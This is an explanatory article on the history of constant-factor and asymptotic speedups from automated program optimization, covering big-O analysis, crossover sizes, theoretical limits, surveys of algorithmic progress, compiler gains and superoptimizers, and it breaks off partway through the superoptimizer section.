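# The historical record of constant-factor and asymptotic speedups from automated program optimization

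## What separates a constant-factor speedup from an asymptotic one?

Program optimization means changing a program so that it gives the same results, usually in less time but sometimes with less memory or energy. Programmers have always done this by hand, and they have built software to do it for almost as long.

Automated program optimization has produced two kinds of speedup. A constant-factor speedup divides running time by roughly the same number at every input size. If the new version takes a fifth of the time on a small input, it takes about a fifth on an enormous one. An asymptotic speedup increases without limit as the input grows. Until 2025, nearly all speedups from automated tools were constant-factor, with exceptions in narrow classes of program. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found many asymptotically faster algorithms, some of which run faster only on inputs too large for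 any computer to hold.

Several kinds of software have produced these gains. Compilers translate the code people write into instructions a processor can run, and apply standard rewrites that make it faster. Superoptimizers search for the fastest instruction sequence equivalent to a given one. Program-transformation systems restructure whole programs, for instance by storing results that the original computes repeatedly. Language models, trained on large amounts of text and code, write faster versions of programs on request. Algorithm-search systems generate many candidate algorithms and keep whichever score best on an automatic test. The strongest AI models of 2026 also devise new algorithms and prove how fast they run. AI research agents edit the code that trains other AI models, run it, and keep the changes that help.

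### Running time and big-O notation

T(n) is the number of elementary steps a program takes on an input of size n, such as the length of a list or the number of rows in a matrix. Inputs of the same size can take different numbers of steps, so T(n) normally refers to the worst case, the most steps that any input of size n requires.

Big-O notation describes how an algorithm's running time T(n) grows with input size n, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms. T(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants C and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ C·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, give the example of a sorting method that needs 0.5(n² + n) steps to alphabetize n filenames, or 500,500 steps for a thousand files. Computer scientists write this as O(n²), dropping the factor of 0.5 and the smaller term.

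It is cleaner to compare two programs by the ratio of the old running time to the new one than by their O bounds, because O is only an upper bound (a program that takes n steps is also O(n²)). The speedup is constant-factor if that ratio stays between two fixed positive numbers as n grows, and asymptotic if it goes to infinity. Sherry and Thompson point out that going from n steps to log₂ n steps gives a speedup of 2 times at n = 4 and 4 times at n = 16. At n = 1 million, the speedup is about 50,000 times.

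*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* gives an example of each kind from ordinary programming. A chemistry simulation ran about a hundred times faster after a three-day rewrite from Python into C. The method stayed the same, so this was a constant-factor speedup. The other example is a translation program that counted how often each French word appears alongside each English word. It took every possible pair of words and scanned every sentence pair for it. With 30,000 words per language and 100,000 sentence pairs, that meant 90 trillion checks. Counting only the word pairs that occur in each sentence pair reduces this to about 10 million. The speedup is a factor of 9 million, and it grows with the square of the vocabulary size, so it is asymptotic.

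### The crossover size

An asymptotically faster algorithm may be no faster on any input that people actually have. It may do more work per step or need lengthy preparation, and big-O notation omits the constant factor that would reflect this extra work.

Suppose an old algorithm costs c₁·nᵃ and a new one costs c₂·nᵇ, with a larger than b. The costs are equal when c₁·nᵃ = c₂·nᵇ. Dividing both sides by c₁·nᵇ gives nᵃ⁻ᵇ = c₂/c₁, and therefore

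n = (c₂/c₁)^(1/(a−b)).

Above this crossover size the new algorithm wins, and below it the old one does.

Take the schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which is cubic, against a method that grows as n^2.807 (the exponent of Strassen's algorithm) but has a constant ten times larger. The exponents differ by 0.193, so the crossover is 10^(1/0.193), or about 152,000. A single matrix of that size, at eight bytes per entry, fills about 185 gigabytes. The tenfold penalty is a round number for illustration, and good implementations of Strassen's algorithm pay off at far more modest sizes. How much earlier depends very steeply on the constant:

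| New algorithm's constant is larger by | Crossover, n³ against n² | Crossover, n³ against n^2.807 | Crossover, n³ against n^2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 10× | 10 | 152,000 | 10 billion |
| 100× | 100 | 23 billion | 10²⁰ |

Constant factors barely matter when two algorithms' exponents differ by a whole power, but they largely determine which is faster when the exponents differ by only a tenth or two. With such a small difference, the algorithm with the lower exponent gains its advantage slowly even past the crossover size. At ten times that size, an n^2.807 algorithm is faster than an n^3 one by a factor of 10^0.193, or about 1.6.

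Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it wins only at input sizes no real computer will meet. Matrix multiplication is the standard example. Sherry and Thompson knew of no actual implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors. They also checked whether this is typical, by reconstructing step counts, constants included, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the problem families they studied. The improvement came out nearly identical with and without the constants, so for most textbook problems the hidden constant has not eaten the gain. (They concede that the families they could not measure may be worse, since complicated algorithms are both harder to count and likelier to have big constants.)

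### A 60,000-fold speedup that is constant-factor throughout

The size of a speedup does not show whether it is constant-factor or asymptotic. In the best-known demonstration, published in *Science* in 2020 as *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson, Emer and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core machine. The plain Python version took seven hours and used 0.0006% of the machine's peak performance, according to PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law*. A Java version was 10.8 times faster than Python, and a C version was 47 times faster. Running the loops in parallel raised the speedup over Python to 366 times, better use of memory raised it to 6,727, and vector instructions raised it to 62,806, which cut the running time to 0.41 seconds.

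An MIT course built around the same example breaks the work into finer steps. Its timings come from a separate run, so they do not match those in *Science*. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, lists them:

| Version | Seconds | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, three nested loops | 21,041.67 | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1 | 18 |
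| Loops in a different order | 177.68 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 54.63 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Loops spread over 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Divide and conquer | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| Vector instructions by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

Python is so much slower than C because its interpreter has to read and decode each statement every time it runs, whereas C is compiled to machine code once, in advance. Changing the loop order helps because it makes better use of the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor. Main memory delivers data in contiguous chunks, and the original order jumped 4,096 entries at a time through one of the matrices, wasting most of each chunk. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) found that 7.7% of memory accesses missed the cache with the original order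 and 1.0% with the better one. The divide-and-conquer version cuts the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the cache. Vector instructions do the same arithmetic on several numbers at once.

Every version in the table performs the same 2n³ = 2³⁷ arithmetic operations, about 137 billion, so none of these optimizations changes the exponent. Many asymptotically faster algorithms work by splitting a problem in half, but the divide-and-conquer version here is still cubic because it replaces one product with eight products of half the size, each requiring an eighth as many operations.

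If the input doubles to n = 8,192, every cubic version should take roughly eight times as long, which is about 47 hours for Python and about three seconds for the fastest version. The fastest version would still be around 53,000 times faster than Python. A method that grows as n^2.807 would take only seven times as long, so each further doubling would make it faster relative to the cubic versions.

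Constant-factor gains on a fixed algorithm are also limited by the hardware. The fastest version in the table already reaches 42% of the machine's peak arithmetic rate, so further tuning could make it at most 2.4 times faster on that machine without reducing the number of operations. The constants also depend on the machine as much as on the code. On a newer computer with 48 cores, Schardl's hand-tuned program was faster than Intel's matrix library, taking 0.052 seconds against 0.061, but it was slower than the library on 24 cores of the same computer.

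### What counts

A speedup counts as automated if software produced the faster version. People may supply the original program, the goal and the tests, and where they also supplied ideas, the record has to say so. By this rule most of the 53,292-fold gain above is not automated. A person rewrote the code in C, reordered the loops, marked them as parallel, divided the matrices into blocks and chose the final vector instructions. The compiler's own contributions, 3.3 from its general optimizations and 1.9 from vector instructions, multiply to about 6. (One could credit the compiler with part of the jump from Python to C as well, but only after somebody had written the C.)

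A speedup also has to be measured against a baseline, either the given program or the best known algorithm. An optimizer can beat the given program with an algorithm people already knew, but to beat the best known algorithm it must find one asymptotically faster than anything published before. The distinction matters a lot in practice because much working code is asymptotically slower than it needs to be. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* mentions a published Facebook method for estimating how close two friends are, which took O(n⁴) steps as written and O(n²) after "a bit of thought". For someone with 500 friends, that is a factor of 250,000, and it required no new computer science. An automated tool that made the same repair would achieve an asymptotic speedup over the given program without advancing the state of the art.

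Telling an asymptotic speedup from a constant-factor one requires either analyzing the algorithm or timing the original and optimized programs at a range of input sizes, because a timing at one size cannot show whether the speedup grows with the input. Timings are weaker evidence than analysis, since a speedup that grows over the tested range may level off at larger sizes.

Some cases sit near the border:

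- Logarithmic factors count as asymptotic, because log n does increase without limit. It increases very slowly, though: from a thousand items to a billion, log₂ n only goes from 10 to 30. If a linear-time algorithm replaces one that takes n·log₂ n steps but has a constant k times larger, the crossover is at n = 2ᵏ. For k = 30 that is about a billion, and for k = 100 it is about 10³⁰.
- Savings in memory traffic count as constant-factor when the number of operations grows as before. In Leiserson's example, computing 4,096 entries of the result as a single row takes 16.8 million memory accesses, while computing them as a 64-by-64 block takes 528,384, or 32 times fewer. For blocks of side s the saving is about s/2, and the size of the cache limits s, however large the matrices get. Some theorists treat cache size as a variable and count only transfers to and from main memory, and on that measure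 blocking is an asymptotic gain. On a real machine there is a limit. Gu, in *I/O (Cache) Efficiency*, lists 2 nanoseconds for an access to the fastest cache and 50 for main memory, so turning every slow access into a fast one would save a factor of 25 at most.
- Parallel hardware gives a constant-factor speedup, because a machine has a fixed number of cores. Eighteen cores gave a factor of 18 in the table, which is as good as it gets. (Parallelizing only the innermost loop instead made the program almost ten times slower than running it on one core.) An algorithm whose total work grows more slowly still counts as asymptotically faster, on any number of cores.
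- Gains on special inputs count as asymptotic for those inputs only. Inverting a matrix takes about n³ steps by the usual method but can take close to n if nearly all the entries are zero. Sherry and Thompson leave such cases out of their survey unless textbooks treat them as problems in their own right. Leaving them out here would hide many of the asymptotic gains that automated tools made before 2025, so they stay in, with the restriction stated.

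Galactic algorithms count as asymptotic speedups too, but a proof that one exists and a program that runs faster are separate achievements.

### Why the distinction might matter for AI that improves AI

Developers keep making AI training runs larger. A constant-factor improvement to the training code saves the same share of computation at every scale, while an asymptotic one saves a larger share of each bigger run, provided the runs are past the crossover. If AI systems could keep finding asymptotic improvements, each round of progress might free more computing power for the next, the kind of loop described by feedback models of AI research. Constant-factor improvements can still produce large gains together. In May 2020 OpenAI reported that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, took 44 times less computation than it had eight years earlier, and *True Stories of Algorithmic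 Improvement* notes that this happened without any big-O breakthrough.

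## How much room is left for asymptotically faster algorithms?

AI systems can keep finding asymptotic improvements only while some remain. The record of human research is more informative about how many are left than the few famous theorems on the subject, which constrain ordinary programs less than their names suggest. On the problems in computer science textbooks, asymptotic improvements have become steadily rarer since the 1970s, and for many of those problems there is a proof that none remain.

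### Why no optimizer is perfect

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as always returning zero. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

A perfect optimizer, one that always finds the fastest equivalent program, would also have to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in general. For any program P, we can write a second program, Q, that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished by then and 0 otherwise. If P never finishes, Q always returns 0, so the fastest equivalent program returns 0 without reading n. If P finishes, Q returns 0 for small n and 1 for large n, so any equivalent program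 has to read n. Running the optimized Q once and checking whether it reads n would therefore show whether P ever finishes.

Compiler writers conclude from this that for every optimizer there is a better one, a result they call the "full employment theorem". Monroe (2009), in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*, describes the same kind of improvement for software that recognizes programs that never finish. Any such recognizer with no false positives misses at least one program that never finishes, and adding that program as a special case gives a better recognizer. Similarly, storing the best version of one program that an optimizer handles badly gives a better optimizer.

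The patched optimizer may be better only on that one program, so the theorem does not imply that further work on optimizers will produce useful speedups. It also does not limit the speedup an optimizer can achieve on the programs people write. The proof needs programs like Q, whose behavior depends on whether arbitrary other code ever finishes, and making a sorting routine faster does not require determining that.

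### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program for an optimizer to find. *Blum Complexity Measures* (2004) gives a version of the theorem in which, for a certain problem, any program that runs in time t(n) can be replaced by one that runs in time log t(n). The theorem also applies to the faster program, so this can be repeated indefinitely.

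The proof constructs a problem from a numbered list of all programs. Each program has a time limit on every input, with much tighter limits for programs later in the list. The correct answer on input n is defined to differ from the output of the first program that finishes within its limit and has not yet been ruled out. This rules that program out. Any program that solves the problem must therefore exceed its own limit on all but finitely many inputs.

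A solver can take a shortcut, however, because only finitely many rulings ever occur among the first k programs. It can store those rulings in a table and simulate only the later programs, which have tighter limits. Increasing k lengthens the table and makes the solver faster, and k can always be increased. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that the sequence of ever-faster programs is incomputable, so no optimizer could step through it.

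Monroe points out that Blum's problems are unnatural, and there is much less evidence about natural ones. The closest natural example is matrix multiplication. Coppersmith and Winograd proved in 1982 that for every method built, like Strassen's, from a fixed identity for small matrices, there is another such method with a lower exponent. Those gains must shrink, though, because the result has n² entries, so the exponent cannot fall below 2. Monroe also gives a condition under which certain natural problems, such as recognizing formulas that are true whatever values their variables take, would have no best algorithm. Proving that this condition holds would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

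### Reaching the best growth rate by brute force

Levin's universal search, which dates from 1973, has the best possible growth rate for problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs every possible program side by side, giving a program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time. To factor a number, for example, it multiplies together the factors each program proposes and stops at the first correct answer.

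Suppose the best program is l bits long and takes time T, including the check. Universal search then takes at most 2ˡ·T. The factor 2ˡ is the same for every input, so the search's running time grows no faster than the best program's, even if nobody has discovered that program. But the factor is about 10³⁰ for a program of only 100 bits, and most useful programs are far longer.

Hutter got rid of the huge multiplier, and of the need for answers that are easy to check. The method starts from any correct program for the problem and does three jobs at once:

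- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some other program p gives the same results within a time bound t_p.
- It spends another 10% computing those bounds for the input at hand, to see which program has the lowest.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest bound so far. If the program does not finish within its allowance, the method doubles the allowance and starts again.

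For every program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5·t_p(x) + d_p·(time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p do not depend on x. The middle term is usually minor for large inputs, because a bound like 2n³ takes very little time to evaluate. If there is a provably correct way to multiply matrices in d·n² log n steps, Hutter's method already does it in 5d·n² log n steps plus a constant. Blum's theorem is no obstacle, because the method ignores programs without a correctness proof.

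The constant c_p covers the search for the proof, and Hutter's estimate of it exceeds 40·2^(l+1) steps for a proof of l bits. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, c_p would be above 10³⁰² steps. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and offers the result partly as a warning about big-O notation, in which 10⁴² counts as O(1).

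Both methods are extreme examples of galactic algorithms, whose constant factors are too large for practical use. In principle, they reach the best growth rate for a very wide class of problems, so the remaining task for algorithm designers is to achieve that rate with a usable constant.

Brute force can be part of a serious algorithm on a small enough scale, though. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that divides the network into tiny pieces and uses exhaustive search to find the best procedure for pieces of that size. They proved that no deterministic algorithm based on comparing weights could have a running time that grows more slowly, but they could not determine how quickly their own algorithm's running time grows. *Find a deterministic linear-time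 comparison-based MST algorithm*, an entry in a list of open problems last checked in August 2026, puts that running time between m and m·α(m,n) steps for a network of n points and m links. The function α stays below 5 for any network that could exist. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a linear-time algorithm whose main ideas came from an AI model. If no comparison-based algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that of the 2002 algorithm, the 2002 algorithm also runs in linear time.

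### How often people have found asymptotic improvements

Sherry and Thompson provide the best base rate. They used the courses at 20 leading computer science programs to pick 11 subfields, such as cryptography, databases and robotics, and chose one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s. This came to 57 textbooks, because some subfields had no early ones. The problems in those books gave 113 algorithm families, each containing all the algorithms that solve one problem.

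"How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" traced algorithm families through more than 1,137 research papers and counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case growth rate of running time. It excluded constant-factor gains, parallel versions, memory savings and approximate answers. The average family had eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements after the first. That makes about 163 improvements across all the families, or roughly two a year since 1940.

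The pace peaked in the 1970s, when 34% of the families known by then improved. Liu (2021) describes a steady decline since then, to 7%, or about eight families, in the 2010s, in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, an MIT thesis based on the same families.

Progress within a family tends to come in a burst. In 1977 Ulf Grenander posed the problem of finding the consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers, and solved it in n³ steps. Within two years Grenander had reduced this to n² and Michael Shamos to n log n, and in 1982 Jay Kadane reduced it to n. For a list of a million numbers, going from n³ to n reduces the number of steps by a factor of 10¹² if the constant factors are similar. The growth rate cannot improve further, because a program has to read all n numbers.

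Sherry and Thompson converted each family's total gain into an average yearly rate and compared it with the improvement in processor speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017:

| Problem size | Median family's gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family outpaces hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion, but families vary widely. Just under half had little or no improvement at any of these sizes, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Families in the fast group typically began with an exponential-time algorithm, whose running time multiplies with each extra item, and later gained a polynomial-time one, whose running time grows as a fixed power of the problem size.

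These rates probably overstate progress in algorithm research somewhat. The first algorithm in a family was often brute force, and 31% of families started with exponential time, so part of the measured progress comes from replacing methods that nobody would have kept for long. Later steps were rarer. On average, a cubic algorithm had a 1.55% chance per year of becoming quadratic, and a quadratic one had a 0.5% chance of becoming linear. The results do not depend much on how one draws the boundaries between families. An undated version of the study, by Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, has 128 families, of which 13% are in the fast group and 45% outpaced hardware at a problem size of a billion.

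The MIT group has since enlarged the dataset to 118 families and more than 800 algorithms. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that 39% of these families now have an algorithm that takes linear time or less. Memory use has improved much less often than speed. In nearly 80% of families, it has not improved asymptotically since the first algorithm.

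Accepting approximate answers leaves more room for faster algorithms, but only for some problems. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) examined the same 118 families and found large gains in about a fifth of them. One is the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of stops. They report that every known exact algorithm for it takes at least exponential time, while a cubic-time algorithm finds a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. An optimizer that has to preserve a program's results cannot replace an exact algorithm with an approximate one.

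### How many textbook problems are already optimal

Algorithm research may have slowed because the remaining improvements are hard to find, or because few remain. Distinguishing between these explanations requires lower bounds, which are proofs that the running time of any algorithm for a problem must grow at least as fast as some rate.

Sorting by comparisons has a known lower bound. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison between two items has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Sorting therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows as n log n. For 1,000 items, that is 8,530 comparisons. Mergesort, which sorts small pieces and merges them, never needs more than 8,977, so no optimizer could reduce its worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 5%. The n log n limit no longer applies if the items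 are integers and the program uses operations other than comparison.

Liu looked for the best lower bound for each of the 113 families and compared it with the best known algorithm. The two matched in 64% of families, and the gap was smaller than a factor of n in another 15%, so Liu concludes that over three-quarters are optimal or close to it.

"Close" is a broad term here. A gap of √n would count, and that is a factor of 1,000 at n = 1 million. Matrix multiplication also counts, although theorists have been working on its gap for half a century. Liu measures input size by the number of entries, so the best exponent known in 2021, about 2.37 in the matrix's side length, becomes about 1.19, against a lower bound of 1.

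The lower bounds also vary in strength. More than half of those on Liu's list are trivial, such as the time it takes to read the input. A trivial bound rules out an asymptotically faster algorithm if the best known one is also linear, as it is for 32 families. For factoring integers or linear programming, it provides almost no information about how much improvement is possible, because the best known algorithms are far slower than linear.

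By Liu's count, 15% of the lower bounds also rest on unproven conjectures. One is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. Trying every combination of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and SETH is roughly the conjecture that no algorithm is substantially faster on every type of formula. In 2015 two teams proved that if SETH is true, computing the edit distance between two strings of length n (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other) takes about n² steps. The best known algorithm takes about that long, so Liu counts the problem as optimally solved.

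In the autumn of 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a weaker conjecture that SETH implies. SETH is therefore false too, and every lower bound that relied on either conjecture has lost that support. This reopens the question of whether edit distance can be computed faster, though the refutation does not provide a faster algorithm. Some bounds may still hold under other hypotheses, since Algorithm Wiki, the MIT group's public database, lists three more that researchers use for the same purpose.

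The other conjecture is P ≠ NP, where Liu's method overstates how much is settled. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Liu treats such problems as having exponential lower bounds if P ≠ NP, and so counts exponential algorithms for them as optimal. But P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial algorithms. It would still allow an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, which is 1,024 steps at n = 100, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2ⁿ. Even an exponential lower bound can leave room for much faster algorithms, since 1.1ⁿ is exponential and is only about 13,800 at n = 100. In 22 of the 113 families, both the best algorithm and the lower bound fall in the exponential category.

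The list's entry for maximum flow shows that the list can be wrong. Liu gives this problem, which is to send as much as possible through a network of pipes with limited capacity, a quadratic lower bound under SETH, but the cited proof concerns harder variants. A year later, Li Chen and colleagues published an algorithm that solves maximum flow in almost linear time, without refuting SETH.

Excluding NP-hard problems and bounds that depend on SETH, between 40% and 50% of the families have a matching lower bound that needs no conjecture. Li and colleagues also put the optimal share at "around half", citing the thesis and a later working paper. Neither people nor AI can improve the worst-case growth rate of exact algorithms for those problems, but it may or may not be possible to improve it for the other half.

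None of these limits applies to gains over the given program, which can be large even in popular software. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* reports speedups of more than 1,000 times from fixing the algorithms for logistic regression and Gaussian mixtures in the machine-learning library scikit-learn.

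## How much have compilers and superoptimizers sped programs up?

Compilers make standard benchmark programs run about three to eight times faster than the same code with optimization switched off. That was already true in 2001, and progress since then has mostly been slow. Nearly all of the gain is constant-factor, although compilers change how running time grows with input size for a few kinds of loop. Superoptimizers have made some short routines up to ten times faster, but whole programs only a few percent faster at best.

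### Proebsting's Law and its tests

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a counterpart to Moore's Law: advances in compilers double computing power every 18 years. He assumed that optimization makes a typical program four times faster and that this took 36 years of compiler research. A factor of four is two doublings, so speed doubled every 18 years, a gain of about 3.9% a year. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) put hardware improvement at 60% a year.

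Proebsting also suggested a test, which is to run benchmark programs with and without optimization and compare the times. Scott did this with the SPEC95 suite on a 600 MHz workstation. Scott measured the unoptimized scores and took the optimized ones from the manufacturer's best reported results for a nearly identical machine. With optimization, the eight integer programs ran 3.3 times faster on average, and the nine floating-point programs, mostly scientific calculations, ran 8.1 times faster. Speedups for individual programs ranged from 2.4 to 17.3 times.

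Scott dated compiler research from 1955, which spreads these gains over 45 years. The integer programs sped up by a little under 3% a year, slower than Proebsting's Law predicts, and the floating-point programs by a little under 5%. The integer speedup of 3.3 is probably too low, because the compiler still improved short instruction sequences with its optimizer off. The floating-point speedup of 8.1 partly reflects the difference between two compilers, because Scott used a different one, GNU Fortran, for the unoptimized programs.

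This kind of test also combines all the gains compilers have made since the 1950s, so it cannot show whether they are still improving. Kapoulkine (2022), in a blog post also called *On Proebsting's Law*, instead compared versions of Clang from 2010 and 2020, using a library for processing 3D models as the test code. Clang is a C and C++ compiler built on the LLVM toolkit. Proebsting's Law predicts a gain of about 50% over that period. The newer compiler's code was typically 10–20% faster, though a few routines became up to 5% slower, and compiling with optimizations took 2.2 times as long. Kapoulkine suggested changing the law's doubling time from 18 years to 50, but conceded that programmers had already tuned this library by hand, so ordinary code might have gained more.

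GCC, the other major free compiler, has improved at a similar pace. Shape of Code's *Peak memory transfer rate is best SPECint performance predictor* fits a trend to Vladimir Makarov's measurements of nine GCC releases from 2003 to 2010, released about a year apart. On that trend, integer programs got 0.6% faster per release in 32-bit code and 1.4% faster in 64-bit code. Recent releases have done somewhat better. In SUSE's *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15*, integer programs ran 5.9% faster with GCC 15 than with GCC 13, which is two years older.

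| Comparison | Period | Gain | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott, integer programs, optimization on against off | 1955–2000 | 3.3 times | 26 |
| Scott, floating-point programs, on against off | 1955–2000 | 8.1 times | 15 |
| Nine GCC releases, integer programs | 2003–2010 | 0.6–1.4% per release | 50–115 |
| Kapoulkine, two versions of Clang | 2010–2020 | 10–20% | 40–75 |
| SUSE, GCC 13 against GCC 15, integer programs | two years | 5.9% | 24 |

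The measured speedup depends heavily on compiler settings. Intel (2025) reported that floating-point programs ran 11.34% faster with GCC 15 than with GCC 14 at the optimization level most people use. At the most aggressive level, the gain across the whole suite was 1.1%. Most of the larger gain came from applying vector instructions to more loops by default, which the aggressive level already did more extensively. In SUSE's tests, one floating-point program ran 39% faster with the newer compiler, while another lost 45% of its speed because its main loop happened to land at an unfavorable memory address.

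### Why most compiler passes give constant factors

A compiler improves a program in a series of passes, each of which applies one kind of rewrite. Register allocation keeps frequently used values in registers, a small set of storage slots inside the processor, so the program accesses memory less often. Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body, which saves the few instructions needed to call and return. Vectorization rewrites loops to use vector instructions, which operate on several numbers at once, such as eight 32-bit numbers.

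A program's running time is the sum

T(n) = c₁·N₁(n) + c₂·N₂(n) + …,

where Nᵢ(n) is the number of times instruction i runs on an input of size n, and cᵢ is the time it takes. Register allocation lowers some of the c's. Vectorization divides some of the N's by a number that the hardware fixes, such as eight. Inlining deletes the calls, but the function's body still runs as often as before, so the saving per call has a fixed limit. If no pass reduces any part of the sum by more than a factor of k, the whole program cannot become more than k times faster at any input size.

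An asymptotic speedup requires a pass to make some Nᵢ(n) grow more slowly, which in practice means that a loop runs fewer times or disappears.

### Exceptions in production compilers

The clearest case is a loop that adds up the numbers from 0 to n − 1. Clang replaces it with the formula n(n − 1)/2, which takes a handful of instructions instead of n additions.

To do this, LLVM describes each variable in a loop by its starting value and how it changes. Here the counter increases by 1 each round, and the total increases by the counter's value. Because the total's increase grows by a fixed amount each round, a simple quadratic formula gives the total after n rounds. If the rest of the program uses only the final total, LLVM computes it from the formula and deletes the loop. The same method works for sums of squares and other polynomials. This is an asymptotic speedup over the given program,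 using a formula that people have known for centuries.

Another exception involves C strings, which do not store their own length. The standard function for finding the length scans the string until it reaches a zero byte. Programmers often write a loop that processes one character at a time and calls this function before each step, so the program scans a string of n characters about n times. If nothing in the loop can change the string, the compiler can compute the length once, before the loop starts. This reduces the work from about n² steps to about 2n, or from a trillion to two million for a string of a million characters.

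Moving a calculation out of a loop usually speeds a program up by only a constant factor. If the calculation is a single multiplication, the loop still runs n times for its other work. Here the growth rate of the running time changes because the calculation contains a loop of its own.

Compilers can also change how memory use grows. Each function call normally reserves some space on the stack, an area of memory that holds the state of unfinished calls. If a function's last action is to call itself, the old state is no longer needed, so the compiler can replace the call with a jump to the start of the function and reuse the space. The stack space for n nested calls is then fixed instead of proportional to n, though the running time still grows as before.

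Some similar-looking replacements give only a constant-factor speedup. A commenter on *Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?* describes code in LLVM that recognizes a hand-written routine for counting the 1 bits in a number and replaces it with a single processor instruction. The speedup is bounded by a constant because any loop in the routine runs at most 64 times on a 64-bit number.

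### Why the exceptions are rare

A compiler may only make a change that it can prove safe for every input, and it often can't prove this for ordinary code. One obstacle is aliasing, where two names in a program may refer to the same memory. Suppose the string loop above converts each letter to upper case and writes it back. Writing a zero byte would shorten the string, so the loop has to keep recomputing the length unless the compiler can rule that out. A write to an apparently unrelated array causes the same problem if the array might overlap the string.

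The C language helps compilers by letting them assume that pointers to different types of data do not overlap, but some real programs break this rule. SUSE found that three programs in the SPEC 2017 suite contain a sorting routine that violates it, and had to turn the assumption off for those routines.

Floating-point arithmetic is another obstacle, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A compiler therefore cannot rearrange a floating-point sum, let alone replace it with a formula, unless the programmer permits different rounding. When SUSE allowed this, the floating-point programs ran 7% faster overall, and one of them ran 57% faster.

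*Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?* gives a more dramatic example. A program stores 5 million numbers in a table with 10 million slots, then adds them up by looking up one key at a time, which means jumping around in memory. The compiler has to keep the additions in that order. The programmer knows that the empty slots contain zeros and that the order doesn't matter, so the program can read the table from start to finish instead. This is about 14 times faster, which is still a constant-factor speedup.

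Compilers also have to finish quickly. Every extra check slows the compilation of all programs, including the great majority that would not benefit, and developers already accept longer compile times for small gains. According to Intel, GCC's developers also restricted vectorization at the common optimization level for several releases because they were concerned about code size.

Finally, replacing a slow algorithm with a fast one requires recognizing what the code computes, and compilers are poor at this. Shape of Code tried 27 ways of writing a small calculation that triples an odd number and adds one, but doubles an even number. GCC 4.6 and LLVM 2.9 each turned them into four different instruction sequences. Recognizing that a page of code sorts a list, whatever method it uses, is much harder.

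### How superoptimizers work

A superoptimizer generates many candidate instruction sequences and tests them against the original, so it does not need a rule for each improvement. The idea goes back at least to a 1979 paper by Christopher Fraser, but the name comes from Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987).

Massalin's program generated every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. It ran each candidate on a few inputs chosen to expose errors quickly, and stopped at the first candidate whose outputs all matched the original program's. Massalin then checked that candidate by hand. Testing allowed the search to cover 50,000 candidates a second, up from about 40 when it compared programs by formal logic, which had limited it to three instructions.

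The best-known result is for a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The compiler used nine instructions, and Massalin estimated that most programmers would use eight, but the search found a version with four. The first adds the number to itself, which moves its sign into the carry flag, a single bit that the processor normally uses for arithmetic on large numbers. The other three use that bit to produce the answer without comparisons or jumps.

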